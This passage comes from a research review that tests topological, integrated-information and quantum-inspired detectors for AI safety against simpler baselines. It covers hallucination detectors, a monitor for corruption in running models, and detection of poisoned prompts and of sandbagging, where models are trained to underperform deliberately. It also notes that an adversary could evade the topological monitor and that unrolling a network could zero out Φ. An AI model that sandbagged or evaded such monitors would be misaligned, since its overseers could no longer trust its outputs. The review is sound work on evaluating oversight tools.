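In a second analysis, Fay and colleagues took one prompt at a time, plotted each neuron's activation in one layer against its activation in the next, and computed a barcode of the resulting points. The average total length of the loop bars differed between clean and poisoned prompts. Shuffling the neurons removed this difference, so the result depends on how neurons pair up across layers and not only on the range of values in each layer. But shuffling also destroys the ordinary correlation between the two layers, which could still explain the result.

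### A spanning forest in the attention map

For each token, or piece of text, an attention head in a language model assigns weights to that token and the ones before it. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much information the head takes from each token. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) introduces TOHA, which turns these weights into distances to look for hallucinations in answers that should be based on documents in the prompt.

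TOHA sets the distance between two tokens to 1 − w, where w is the attention weight from one to the other. It sets all distances within the prompt to zero and adds up the lengths of the component bars. Bazarova and colleagues prove that this total is the length of the minimum spanning forest, the shortest set of links that attaches every response token to the prompt, directly or through other response tokens. The score is this length divided by the number of response tokens. A high score means the response is only weakly attached to the prompt.

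An even simpler quantity is often the same number. Link each response token to whichever earlier token it attends to most, and add up those distances:

$$\text{TOHA total} \;\le\; \sum_{i \in \text{response}} \left(1 - \max_{j<i} w_{ij}\right)$$

The right-hand side is the length of a valid forest, so the shortest forest cannot be longer. If every response token gives at least half its attention to one earlier token, the two sides are equal, because every unused link is then at least as long as every link in the forest. For example, if three response tokens have strongest weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, both sides equal 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7. We need only the largest number in each row of the attention map to compute the right-hand side.

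TOHA uses at most ten heads. It uses 100 labelled examples to rank heads by how much higher they score hallucinated answers than grounded ones. Bazarova and colleagues evaluated it on separate data, so the test set did not influence the choice of heads, and averaged the results over five splits. On one model, Llama-2-13B, they also gave a linear probe the same number of labels. The AUROCs were as follows.

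| Task | TOHA | Linear probe | Best of eight other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers (MS MARCO) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Conversational questions (CoQA) | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| One-sentence summaries (XSum) | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Some of the other methods compare several answers to the same prompt, and in this table they use only a few extra answers. With 20 extra answers, the strongest of them, SelfCheckGPT, reached 0.88 on the conversational questions. It also beat TOHA on some tasks with other models, though it required much more computation.

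The two tasks with the highest scores had unusual labels. Bazarova and colleagues counted an answer as grounded only if it matched the reference answer exactly, and as hallucinated only if it had little overlap with the reference and GPT-4o confirmed the error. These rules excluded correct answers in the model's own words, which are probably harder to classify. Reference answers in SQuAD are phrases from the passage, so a grounded answer there is largely a copy. Many of the heads TOHA selected are known copying heads, which match the current text to earlier occurrences of it, so their good performance is not surprising.

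TOHA has been compared with a larger number of simple alternatives than most topological detectors. Replacing the forest with the spanning tree of the whole graph lowered AUROC on CoQA from about 0.9 to between 0.60 and 0.75 for the two models tested. In a separate test with classifiers trained on all heads, the forest lengths beat attention entropy, the attention given to the first token and several other features. On Mistral 7B, they reached 0.98 on CoQA, compared with 0.77 for entropy. They also beat the attention-ratio features from another detector, Lookback Lens. These results are good evidence that attachment to earlier text is more informative than the alternatives tested. Those alternatives did not include the strongest weight in each row, so it remains unclear whether the forest itself adds anything.

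### Loops across layers

In *HalluZig*, Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026) detect hallucinations from loops in a model's attention. They average the attention heads in each layer, keep the strongest 10% of the weights as links between tokens, and follow the loops from layer to layer. They use zigzag persistence, which extends ordinary persistent homology to allow links to be removed as well as added, so it can record when a loop appears and how many layers it lasts. They then train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on summaries of these lifetimes.

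The number of loops in a graph without filled triangles follows a simple formula:

$$\text{loops} = \text{links} - \text{points} + \text{connected pieces}$$

A text of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs of tokens, so keeping the strongest 10% gives 495 links. The graph then has between 396 and 464 loops, however the model distributes its attention. With 200 tokens it has at least 1,791. The count at each layer therefore depends mostly on the length of the text, which makes response length an obvious baseline. Zigzag persistence adds the lifetimes of the loops, which depend on whether the same links survive from one layer to the next. The share of links that neighbouring layers have in common would measure this more directly.

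The loops in these graphs, some of which Samaga and colleagues suggest may represent circular reasoning, appear only when the graph ignores the direction of attention. A token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a path of attention that leaves a token never returns to it. If a third token attends to the first two, and the second attends to the first, the undirected graph has a loop even though nothing about it is logically circular.

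The paper's main tables give the best run over several random seeds, and an appendix gives averages over five. These AUROCs for the best-performing summary, called a persistence image, show that the difference matters on the two question-answering datasets.

| Dataset and model | HalluZig, best run | HalluZig, average | Best simpler attention baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.733 | 0.659 | 0.589 |
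| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.641 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.730 | 0.683 | 0.748 |
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.712 | 0.673 | 0.694 |

On average, HalluZig beat the simpler methods on TruthfulQA but not on NQ-Open, where the best baselines used eigenvalues computed from the attention maps. The TruthfulQA result is uncertain because the labels were very unbalanced. The second most common label covered only 91 of 817 answers, so a test set of one-fifth of the answers would include about 18 with that label.

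HalluZig did better on Wikipedia-style passages with human labels. Its average AUROC with Llama-2-7B was 0.787, compared with 0.723 for a simple attention score from an earlier paper. It also beat a version that computed topology separately in each layer, which suggests changes between layers matter. But Samaga and colleagues did not test a non-topological measure of those changes. They also did not compare HalluZig with TOHA, which they cite, or with a probe on the model's hidden states.

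### Neural persistence and the variance of the weights

Only one of the topological measures of neural networks discussed here has been fully checked against a simpler quantity. *Neural Persistence* (Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues, 2018) proposed a measure of how complex a trained network is. It uses only the network's weights, which are the strengths of its connections, and no input data.

To compute it, divide the absolute value of every weight by the largest in the network, so that all lie between 0 and 1. Treat a layer as a graph that links each input unit to each output unit, and add links from strongest to weakest. The links that join separate clusters form a maximum spanning tree, the counterpart of Kruskal's tree for strengths instead of distances. Apart from a constant that some versions add, the usual form of the measure is

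$$\text{NP} = \sqrt{\sum_{w \,\in\, \text{tree}} (1-w)^2}$$

Rieck and colleagues scale this value for the size of the layer and average it over the layers.

The result depends partly on where the strong weights are. Suppose a layer has three inputs, three outputs, four weights of 1 and five weights of 0.2. If the strong weights all connect the same two inputs to the same two outputs, the tree can use only three of them, because the fourth would close a loop. It then uses two weak weights to reach the remaining input and output, and NP is 1.13. If the same four strong weights form a chain instead, the tree uses all of them and only one weak weight, and NP is 0.80.

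The main application was early stopping, which means ending training before a network starts to memorise its examples. Engineers normally watch performance on held-out data, but Rieck and colleagues stopped when neural persistence no longer grew. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, this ended training about half an epoch (half a pass through the training data) earlier on average and lowered accuracy by 0.08 percentage points. The method needs no held-out data, so those examples can be used for training.

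The researchers also tried simpler quantities. The clustering coefficient, which measures how tightly a network's nodes group together, could not distinguish well-trained networks from sabotaged ones. A norm of all the weights, which measures their overall size, never triggered early stopping. The researchers took this failure as a sign that neural persistence captures otherwise hidden information.

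Five years later, Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023) tested a different simple quantity in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*. They proved bounds showing that neural persistence depends mainly on the variance of the weights and on how concentrated the large weights are on particular units. To separate the two, they shuffled the weights within each layer, which leaves the variance unchanged but destroys any pattern in how the weights are arranged.

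In single-layer classifiers, shuffling the weights changed neural persistence substantially, so their arrangement mattered. Even so, the logarithm of the weights' variance explained about 99% of the differences in neural persistence between classifiers trained on the same dataset.

The result was clearer in deeper networks, with two to four layers. Girrbach and colleagues trained 20 of these for each of 72 combinations of architecture and dataset. Statistical tests detected an effect of shuffling in 60 of the 72 first layers, but in none of the 144 later ones. In most later layers, shuffling changed neural persistence by less than 0.02, about as much as a different random start would. Neural persistence in those layers is roughly a measure of variance.

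Variance also worked for early stopping. Training ran two epochs longer on average and gave slightly higher test accuracy. The original result was therefore real and useful, but it did not need topology. The norm that failed in 2018 is closely related to the variance, so its failure may have come from details such as scaling.

Girrbach and colleagues then tried to repair the measure with deep graph persistence. It first puts the weights of every layer on a common scale, then gives each path from a network input to an output the strength of its weakest link. Each input and output are connected as strongly as the strongest path between them, and the spanning tree uses these connections. The new measure no longer follows the variance, but it was no better for early stopping. They conclude that it remains difficult to use a network's weights alone to judge how well it will generalise. A version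 that also uses input data did better than an earlier topological method at detecting corrupted images.

### A torus and a distance check

A monitor posted in 2026 to LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, uses topology to look for corruption inside a running AI system. The monitor, developed on consumer hardware, represents the system's states as points on a four-dimensional torus, a higher-dimensional relative of a doughnut's surface. It uses persistent homology to check whether the points' shape still matches a verified healthy baseline. The monitor detected every corruption in synthetic data with no false positives. Its accuracy was 89.2% on hidden states from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and a second run gave a stable result.

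The monitor was inspired by a 2022 study in *Nature* of grid cells, brain cells that help animals track their position. Neuroscientists recorded the cells' activity and found that it formed a torus. The monitor's author instead chose a torus to represent the states. Their position on it is therefore not evidence that GPT-2 has a toroidal structure, although the representation could still help detect changes.

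The post gives a sample size of 1,000 and describes it as too small. But at that size, chance would move an accuracy of 89.2% by only about two percentage points either way, so it matters more whether a simpler check would have done as well. The post compares the monitor's fault tolerance with that of Byzantine methods, which let computers agree when some of them are faulty, but it doesn't report any other detector's accuracy on the same GPT-2 states.

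The obvious candidate is the distance of a new state x from the average healthy state μ, adjusted for how much healthy states normally vary:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the healthy states, and D is the Mahalanobis distance, a standard way to find outliers. If healthy states vary by 5 units in one direction and 50 in another, a shift of 40 units is far outside the usual range in the first direction but ordinary in the second. An experimenter could compute D from the original hidden states, set the threshold using only healthy states, and test the detector on the same corruptions. If the healthy states form several groups, the distance to the nearest healthy state would be a better check.

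If a distance check also reached 89%, the torus would add nothing to detection on this task, whereas a result of only 70% would be good evidence for the author's approach. Anyone can make this comparison because the author has published the code. The author describes accidental corruption as the main target and acknowledges that an adversary could corrupt the reasoning while preserving the topological signature.

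### Robustness, labels and explanation

People who favour topological detectors can accept that a simpler method is sometimes just as accurate. They argue that topological detectors are more robust to distortion, need fewer labels, or explain a difference that a probe only detects. The published comparisons test some of these claims more thoroughly than others.

| Detector | Is it more robust? | Does it need fewer labels? | Does topology explain the difference? |
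|---|---|---|---|
| Barcodes of Fay and colleagues | One small test, without a rival method | Not tested | Partly tested, by shuffling neurons |
| TOHA | Tested on new datasets, without a rival method | Tested against a probe on one model, with good results | Partly tested, through copying heads |
| HalluZig | Tested on a new model, against one simple score | Not tested | Not tested against simpler changes between layers |
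| Neural persistence | Not tested against variance | Needs no held-out data, but neither does variance | Tested by shuffling weights, and failed in later layers |
| Toroidal monitor | Not tested against a distance check | Not tested | Not tested |

The argument for robustness starts from the theorem that no bar's start or end moves by more than δ if no distance between points changes by more than δ. The average distance between the points also can't change by more than δ, so the theorem doesn't show that topology is more robust than that average. The theorem guarantees little when points are added. For example, adding a point at 100 to points at 0, 1 and 3 raises the average length of the component bars from 1.5 to 33.3.

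Fay and colleagues tested their method's robustness on attacks from a public competition, some of which contestants had designed to evade an earlier detector. As predicted, the attack barcode had fewer loops than the clean one (4 compared with 12). But the average component bar, their most informative feature in the main experiment, was shorter for the attacks instead of longer. They attribute this to a few points that lay very close together, and note that the median moved in the expected direction. The attack barcode also had only 50 component bars, compared with 64 for the clean one, which suggests that it came from fewer distinct points, and fewer points usually form fewer loops.

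TOHA kept most of its accuracy on the two summary datasets when Bazarova and colleagues chose its heads on a different dataset. But its AUROCs there were only 0.60 and 0.66 with Mistral 7B to begin with, so they could not fall far before reaching chance (0.5). HalluZig beat the simple attention score by 3 and 7 percentage points when Samaga and colleagues trained it on one model and tested it on another. However, both models processed passages from the same dataset, so any feature of the text, such as the number of tokens, would have transferred too.

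TOHA has the strongest case for needing few labels. With 100 labels, it beat the probe on all five tasks, though only barely on news summaries, and its accuracy held up with 50. A version with no labels, which averaged the four strongest copying heads, reached 0.89 on CoQA with Llama-2-7B and 0.77 with Mistral 7B. This result also supports an explanation of TOHA based on copying, because Bazarova and colleagues chose those heads for copying rather than for how well they detect hallucinations. However, the strongest weight in each row might capture copying just as well.

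Fay and colleagues rely most on the claim that topology explains what a probe only detects. They report the same signature for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. They trained two models to answer certain questions wrongly unless the prompt contained a password. The barcodes perfectly separated the conditions with and without the password, but checking the prompts for the password would have separated them too.

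The description generalized less well than the classification. In the last layer of Mistral 7B, loops formed later when the model answered correctly, the opposite of the pattern for prompt injection. Because the pattern changes direction between attacks and layers, the description can still be accurate for each case, but it is not a general signature of adversarial influence. To test whether loops add anything to the description, an experimenter could rescale the clean and poisoned clouds to the same average distance, match their spanning-tree lengths as closely as possible, and count the loops again.

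## Measures of integrated information as detectors

Integrated information (Φ) has many definitions, and the one that integrated information theory now uses can be computed only for very small systems. Anyone building a detector on Φ must therefore first pick a version or a proxy. Persistent homology, by contrast, has a standard definition, and its barcodes can be computed exactly for thousands of points.

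### The whole minus its parts

The simplest version, whole-minus-sum integrated information, uses mutual information I, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. For a system X split into parts M¹, M² and so on, it is

$$\varphi = I(X_{t-\tau};X_t)-\sum_k I(M^k_{t-\tau};M^k_t)$$

The first term is how much the whole system's state reveals about its state τ time steps later. The sum adds up how much each part reveals about its own later state.

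For the two random switches that swap positions at every tick, the pair's state gives 2 bits of information about its next state, and each switch's state gives no information about its own next state, so φ = 2 − 0 − 0 = 2.

Now suppose that one coin flip puts both switches in the same position, and each then keeps copying that shared bit. The pair's current state gives 1 bit of information about its next state, but each switch alone gives the same bit, so the formula subtracts it twice and φ = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Mediano and colleagues point out that a negative score is reasonable if φ is read as a balance between complementary and duplicated information.

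Other versions give different answers for the same two pairs, in bits:

| Measure | What it counts | Swapped bits | Shared bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum | Information lost by splitting the system | 2 | −1 |
| Stochastic interaction | Uncertainty gained by splitting it | 2 | 0 |
| Decoder-based | Information lost by a decoder that ignores links between parts | 2 | 0 |
| Causal density | Average flow of information from one unit to another | 1 | 0 |
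| Integrated synergy | Information that only the parts together provide | 0 | 0 |

The swapping pair has zero synergy because each switch on its own reveals one of the two bits in the pair's next state. This value depends on the definition of duplicated information, which researchers have not agreed on. The rule that Mediano and colleagues used for continuous data would give a synergy of 1 bit.

The first two measures in the table both derive from a 2008 version of Φ, which assumed that the system was equally likely to have started in any of its possible states. Under that assumption, the information lost by splitting a system equals the uncertainty gained. Real systems rarely visit all their states equally often, so the two quantities differ, and each became a separate measure. The difference between them is the mutual information between the parts at a single moment. It is 1 bit for the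 switches that share a coin flip, which is why one measure gives −1 and the other 0.

Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, classified the possible measures by three choices: how to split the system (5 options), which probability distributions to compare (12) and how to compare them (7). Requiring a few attractive properties reduces the 420 combinations to a handful, so the choice need not be arbitrary.

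### Choices that change the ranking

The disagreements persist in larger systems. Mediano and colleagues simulated such systems, varying how strongly the nodes influenced one another and how much shared noise made them move together. Stochastic interaction mostly followed the shared noise. A geometric measure, based on the distance to a similar system with the links between its parts cut, mostly followed the strength of the connections. Whole-minus-sum behaved erratically. In most tests, the other three measures in the table behaved as a measure of integration should, and Mediano and colleagues recommend developing them.

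The six measures also ranked six networks of eight nodes. One was a ring in which each node influences both its neighbours, and another was designed to have high Φ. Four measures ranked the designed network above the ring, and the other two ranked it below. A researcher who had predicted that the designed network would be more integrated could therefore have confirmed or contradicted the prediction, depending on which measure they chose.

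Synergy and the geometric measure ranked all six networks in the same order as a simple control, the information that the whole system's past gives about its present. That control is the first term of the formula above, with nothing subtracted. Comparing the whole with its parts therefore did not change the ranking of these networks under either measure.

The ranking also depended on the overall strength of the connections. At 90% of the strength at which activity would grow without limit, a simple one-way ring had a higher whole-minus-sum score than the networks designed for high Φ, but at 50% the designed networks scored highest.

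The time step can matter just as much. The swapping switches have a φ of 2 bits when τ is one tick. After two ticks, each switch is back in its original position, so that position perfectly predicts the current one and φ = 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. At three ticks, φ is 2 bits again. If nobody knows a system's natural time scale, a researcher could try several values of τ and then justify the one that gave the desired result.

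The usual convention is to split a system at its weakest division, but even this has several versions. Some adjust for the sizes of the parts, and some always split the system into single units. Mediano and colleagues considered only equal halves, which make up 35 of the 127 ways to divide eight nodes in two. They report that the whole-minus-sum measure became more erratic when they allowed unequal divisions.

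### Why exact Φ stops at a few units

The measures above need only a record of what the system did, but the theory's own Φ requires more. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, by Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, including the theory's founder, Giulio Tononi, describes the current procedure. The experimenter starts with a table of the probability of moving from every possible state to every other, which should be obtained by manipulating the system. The experimenter then looks for the set of units with the most integrated information, testing each set at its weakest division. The units may be single components or groups of them, and may update over one time step or several.

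Four on-off units have 16 states, but 20 units have about a million. The table of transitions between those states has about a trillion entries, and there are some 52 trillion ways to divide the units into parts. A language model has thousands of activations in each layer, so results on large models rely on proxies, which may replace Φ with a simpler quantity or the model with a very small summary of it.

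Φ is zero for a strictly feedforward network of any size, and showing this requires no search over possible divisions. In such a network, signals never return to an earlier unit. The theory tests a division of a network into two groups by cutting the connections that run in one direction between them and seeing what changes. If we divide a feedforward network into an earlier group and a later group, no connections run from the later group to the earlier one, so cutting in that direction changes nothing. Φ is determined by the division whose cut changes the least, so it is zero.

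*Intelligence Without Consciousness the Rise of the IIT Zombies* (2025) presents a proof of this result for version 3.0 of the theory and applies it to ordinary language models. It also reports that the theorem correctly predicted Φ in all 30 small networks tested, but the theorem predicts Φ only for the 18 feedforward ones.

The simpler measures can be positive even when influence runs only one way. Suppose one switch takes a new random position at every tick and a second copies the first one's last position. The theory's Φ is zero because the second switch never influences the first. But the pair's current state carries 1 bit of information about its next state, while neither switch's current position carries any about its own next position, so the whole-minus-sum score is 1. A positive score for a language model may therefore be a correct value of the simpler measure, even though the theory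 gives the same model a Φ of zero.

Φ, the measure of integrated information, is zero for every feedforward model, so it can't distinguish dangerous feedforward models from harmless ones. A programmer can also unroll a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps into a longer feedforward network with the same outputs. Critics of integrated information theory use this fact in the unfolding argument. Unrolling a dangerous agent's network could therefore reduce its Φ to zero without changing what the agent does.

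Marshall and colleagues accept that systems that behave the same way can have different Φ. They argue that the functions an AI system performs do not make it conscious, and that whether its physical make-up could do so remains to be studied. On this view, moving a model to a different kind of chip could change its Φ without changing any of its outputs. That may be right for a measure of consciousness, but a safety detector has to track what the model will do.

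### A brain index that worked on new patients

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) is a good reason not to dismiss measures inspired by integrated information theory. Doctors can use it to assess whether a patient who doesn't respond might still be conscious. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* describes the procedure. A magnetic pulse stimulates the brain, and electrodes on the scalp record the response for 300 milliseconds. Software turns the response into a table of zeros and ones that records which areas reacted and when. It then uses the Lempel–Ziv algorithm, which shortens repetitive data, to measure how well the table compresses.

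A response gets a high score only if it spreads widely and differs between areas, because one that stays in one place or is the same everywhere compresses well. The score therefore combines integration and differentiation, the two properties that the theory associates with consciousness.

In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) first tested the index on 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious, including healthy volunteers and patients with brain injuries. The recordings covered wakefulness, unconsciousness, and states in which people have experiences but are disconnected from their surroundings. One threshold separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions with 100% sensitivity and specificity. The researchers chose the threshold using the same data, but luck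 does not plausibly explain perfect separation in a sample this large.

They then applied the cut-off to patients who could not report their experiences. It detected 36 of 38 patients (94.7%; 95% Wilson interval 83% to 99%) in a minimally conscious state, who show slight but definite signs of awareness. Nine of the 43 patients in a vegetative state, who show no such signs, also scored in the conscious range. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that these nine may have a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour doesn't reveal. They could also be false positives, and the false-positive rate in such patients is unknown because nobody can check whether they are conscious.

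Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, applied the same fixed cut-off to 24 new patients in Moscow. The index detected 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients, and 4 of 11 unresponsive patients also scored above the cut-off. Two of the researchers had worked on the 2016 study, so the replication was not fully independent. Across both studies, the index detected 47 of 50 minimally conscious patients.

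The index does not separate vegetative from minimally conscious patients as cleanly as early results suggested. In the first ranges, published in 2013, six vegetative patients scored 0.19 to 0.31 and six minimally conscious patients scored 0.32 to 0.49, without overlap. The later cut-off was also 0.31, but 13 of the 54 unresponsive patients in the two larger studies scored above it. Some of those 13 may be conscious, which would mean the index classified them correctly and they were misdiagnosed.

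The success of PCI supports the idea that conscious brains respond to a pulse in a widespread and varied way, but it is much weaker evidence for integrated information theory. PCI doesn't divide the brain into parts or compare the whole with their sum, and other theories that link consciousness to communication across the brain could predict the same result. *Quantifying arousal and awareness in altered states of consciousness* describes an index based on deep learning that doesn't use Φ but also separated low from high awareness perfectly in sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury. Its correlation with PCI was between 0.77 and 0.89.

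### Artificial agents and language models

Researchers calibrated the cut-off of 0.31 on human brains, and the method behind it can fail in machines. In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) built gridworld agents with components taken from rival theories of consciousness, then removed components to see what they contributed. The simplest agent reacts only to what it currently sees, and a second has an ordinary recurrent memory. A third adds a workspace of four memory slots whose contents feed into its decisions. A fourth also has a self-model, which estimates whether its next decision will be correct. Phua trained each design from 20 random starting points.

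Removing the self-model left accuracy at about 88% but reduced the AUROC of the agent's confidence from 0.92 to 0.50. Removing the workspace reduced success on a two-part memory task from 99.5% to zero. Both results follow mostly from the agent's architecture, because its confidence depended only on the self-model and the cues it had to remember reached it only through the workspace.

Phua tested integration with an adapted version of PCI rather than by computing Φ. The test injected a pulse of noise into an agent and measured how well its later activity compressed. If the score tracked integration, the workspace agent should have scored highest, because all its decisions depend on one shared store.

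| Agent | Average complexity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to current view | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| Recurrent memory | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Workspace | 0.33 | 0.02 |

The workspace agent scored lowest, so far below the recurrent agent that the AUROC for the predicted direction must be close to 0. Phua reports this as a negative result and suggests that a shared store makes activity more repetitive and so easier to compress. Where the pulse was injected may also matter. Phua describes injecting it into the workspace, but the two simpler agents have no workspace, so they must have received it somewhere else.

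Phua also tried using the difference in complexity between an agent's correct and incorrect trials to predict how much its accuracy fell under unfamiliar conditions. This difference explained only about 2% of the variation beyond the 15% explained by how widely the workspace shared information.

Li (2025), in *Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?*, computed Φ itself for language models, but on a simplified system. Li ran four open models, each with at least 7 billion parameters, on people's answers to tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or intend. Li then tested whether Φ, computed from the models' activations, was higher for better answers. To make this possible, Li reduced the thousands of activations for each token to four numbers and recorded only whether each was above or below its average. This left 16 states,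 few enough for the official software to compute Φ. As a baseline, Li used ordinary summaries of the same activations that are not defined in terms of consciousness.

Li found no statistically significant signs of consciousness by these criteria. Including the baseline was good practice, because without it a positive result might have reflected differences that any summary of the activations would show. But the null result provides little evidence about the theory, because the four numbers are statistical summaries, not physical parts that act on one another, and Li estimated their transitions by observing a sequence of tokens instead of intervening. The scores also described how well people, not the models, had answered.

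Researchers have tried to train for Φ as well as measure it. *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* reports that language models performed poorly when trained directly on a reward based on Φ. The researchers then relaxed some constraints in the calculation and rewarded a related quantity, intrinsic information, instead. Any improvement under the new reward is therefore evidence only about intrinsic information.

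Surveys of the field reach similar conclusions. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the results of methods that examine models' internals, including those based on integrated information, as "negative or inconclusive". According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), there is no agreed measure of consciousness for language models. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) discusses work on integrated information that is mainly conceptual, such as checking ChatGPT against the theory's axioms.

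None of these studies tried to distinguish dangerous systems from harmless ones. Altman draws an analogy between his entropy and Φ but doesn't compute Φ. The study of joint information in attention heads measured task performance. Nobody appears to have published a safety detector based on Φ with results on held-out systems.

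## Comparisons with strong baselines and with the formalism removed

Researchers can use two controlled comparisons to test whether a borrowed formalism adds anything. In a matched-baseline test, the experimenter gives a standard method the same inputs, labels and tuning as the new one. In an ablation, the experimenter removes the formalism from the new method and retrains what is left.

Suppose a quantum-inspired detector has an AUROC of 0.90 and a tuned logistic regression has 0.80. The detector is better, but perhaps only because its designers rescaled the inputs. If its AUROC stays at 0.90 without the quantum part, an ordinary component produced the advantage. If it falls to 0.80, the quantum part matters within that design, though another classical method might still reach 0.90. Girrbach and colleagues ran both tests on neural persistence, with the variance of the weights as the baseline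 and shuffled weights as the ablation.

### Twelve quantum models on 160 datasets

Bowles and colleagues, who work at the quantum computing company Xanadu, began their benchmark by searching for papers posted before the end of 2023 with "quantum machine learning" and "outperform" in the title or abstract. They found 55 relevant papers. About 40% claimed that a quantum model beat a classical one, and about half claimed that a modified quantum method beat the original. Only three found that a quantum model did not outperform a classical one. One of these attributed this to noisy hardware, and another predicted that future quantum computers would do better.

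That makes roughly 22 reported wins over classical models and three reports of no win. Searching for "outperform" favours papers that report a win, but other terms, such as "better than", gave similar patterns.

To choose models without favouring weak or strong ones, Bowles and colleagues started with 3,500 papers and kept those with at least 30 citations that proposed a suitable classifier. They drew 15 of the 29 that remained at random and could implement 11, which gave them 12 quantum models. They compared these with standard versions of a small neural network, a support vector machine and a small convolutional network. The 160 datasets came from six sources, most of them artificial. Not every model ran on every dataset, because simulating quantum circuits is slow.

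Every model, quantum or classical, went through the same tuning, a grid search with cross-validation. Some models ranged from near-chance to near-perfect accuracy depending on their settings, so tuning only the quantum or only the classical models can determine which kind scores better.

The classical model had the best average rank in each of the three model families. The neural network came first in four of the seven benchmarks for its family, and the dressed quantum circuit, a hybrid with a quantum circuit between two trainable classical layers, came first in the other three. Nearly all the quantum models did badly on one of the simplest tasks, separating points on either side of a flat boundary, which the classical models solved almost perfectly.

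Bowles and colleagues also explain why a high score can mean little without a baseline. They examined 15 papers on quantum models that used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. More than half shrank the images or otherwise reduced the number of inputs, and 11 used only two of the ten digits. A linear classifier can tell 0 from 1 with almost 100% accuracy, so the same accuracy from a quantum model is not evidence of any special ability.

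### Removing the entanglement

For the ablation, Bowles and colleagues built circuits without entanglement. Each qubit then evolves separately, so an ordinary computer can simulate the circuit at any size. An unentangled kernel method, which classifies new points by their similarity to known ones, ranked above all the entangled kernel methods and below only the classical support vector machine. Only the classical network, the dressed quantum circuit and the quantum Boltzmann machine consistently beat an unentangled quantum neural network. The data re-uploading classifier, which feeds the inputs into the circuit repeatedly, beat it occasionally.

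They then removed the entangling operations from those three quantum models and retested them on reduced MNIST images with up to nine inputs. The dressed circuit was just as accurate as before. The data re-uploading classifier became less accurate, and the quantum Boltzmann machine did too, to some extent.

These two exceptions show that entanglement can help a model. They don't settle whether it is essential, because deleting gates also makes a circuit less flexible, and a better unentangled design might recover the lost performance. In the data re-uploading classifier, accuracy also fell when Bowles and colleagues removed the learned weights that rescale each input before it enters the circuit, so part of the benefit came from ordinary multiplication.

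The Boltzmann machine is the exception most relevant to Altman's detector. In the benchmark, its Hamiltonian has the form

$$H = \sum_j a_j Z_j + \sum_j b_j X_j + \sum_{j>k} c_{jk} Z_j Z_k$$

The operators Z and X each act on one qubit, and the coefficients a, b and c depend on the input. The last sum couples pairs of qubits. Deleting it gives the unentangled version, whose density matrix is a product state. Altman's published Hamiltonian has no coupling term either, so it resembles the version that did worse. The benefit of coupling in this benchmark is therefore not evidence for his detector.

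### Two comparisons from 2026

The rotations of a single qubit form a mathematical group called SU(2). Unit quaternions, sets of four numbers whose squares add to 1, describe the same rotations using ordinary arithmetic. A network built from quaternions therefore keeps the local geometry of a quantum circuit but has no entanglement or quantum measurement. *Classical SU(2) Models Match or Exceed Shallow Variational Quantum Circuits* (Fulton, Tsapara and Fulton, 2026) compares such a network with an ordinary one and with two simulated quantum circuits. All four classified images from the same precomputed features.

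| Images | Ordinary network | Quaternion network | Circuit without entanglement | Circuit with entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST), 16 features | 93.5% | 93.6% | 87.5% | 88.2% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST), 16 features | 84.6% | 84.5% | 82.0% | 82.6% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10), 16 features | 40.2% | 37.9% | 35.1% | 34.9% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10), 512 features | 47.1% | 45.8% | 41.7% | 32.5% |

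Entanglement raised accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points on the digits and the clothing, averaged over three runs. The unentangled circuit's accuracy varied by about one point between runs, so the gain could be chance. The nine-point loss in the last row is also less certain than it looks, because the entangled circuit's accuracy there had a standard deviation of 3.2 points, and a single run with a third more training data reached 39.1%.

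The ablation is clean because the entangling gates have no trainable parameters, so removing them leaves the parameter count unchanged. The comparison with the classical networks is less even. On 16 features, the ordinary network had 1,738 trainable parameters, the quaternion network 1,000 and each quantum model 162. By the published design, only 24 of those 162 are in the circuit. The rest reduce the 16 features to four angles and convert six measured values into a classification. The classical networks have no such bottleneck, and the 16 features came from training the ordinary network.

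Fulton and colleagues acknowledge that the bottleneck may explain some of the gap and that they did not isolate its effect. An experimenter could isolate it by replacing the circuit with a small classical layer that has the same four inputs and six outputs.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning*, tried to make the comparison fairer by shrinking the classical models to roughly the size of the quantum ones. They tested seven pairs, five of them on noisy four-by-four images of bars or stripes. The classical model was more accurate in all five, including these four:

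| Type of model | Quantum accuracy | Classical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 95.0% | 98.1% |
| Support vector machine trained with the Pegasos algorithm | 90.6% | 95.6% |
| Convolutional network | 81.9% | 82.5% |
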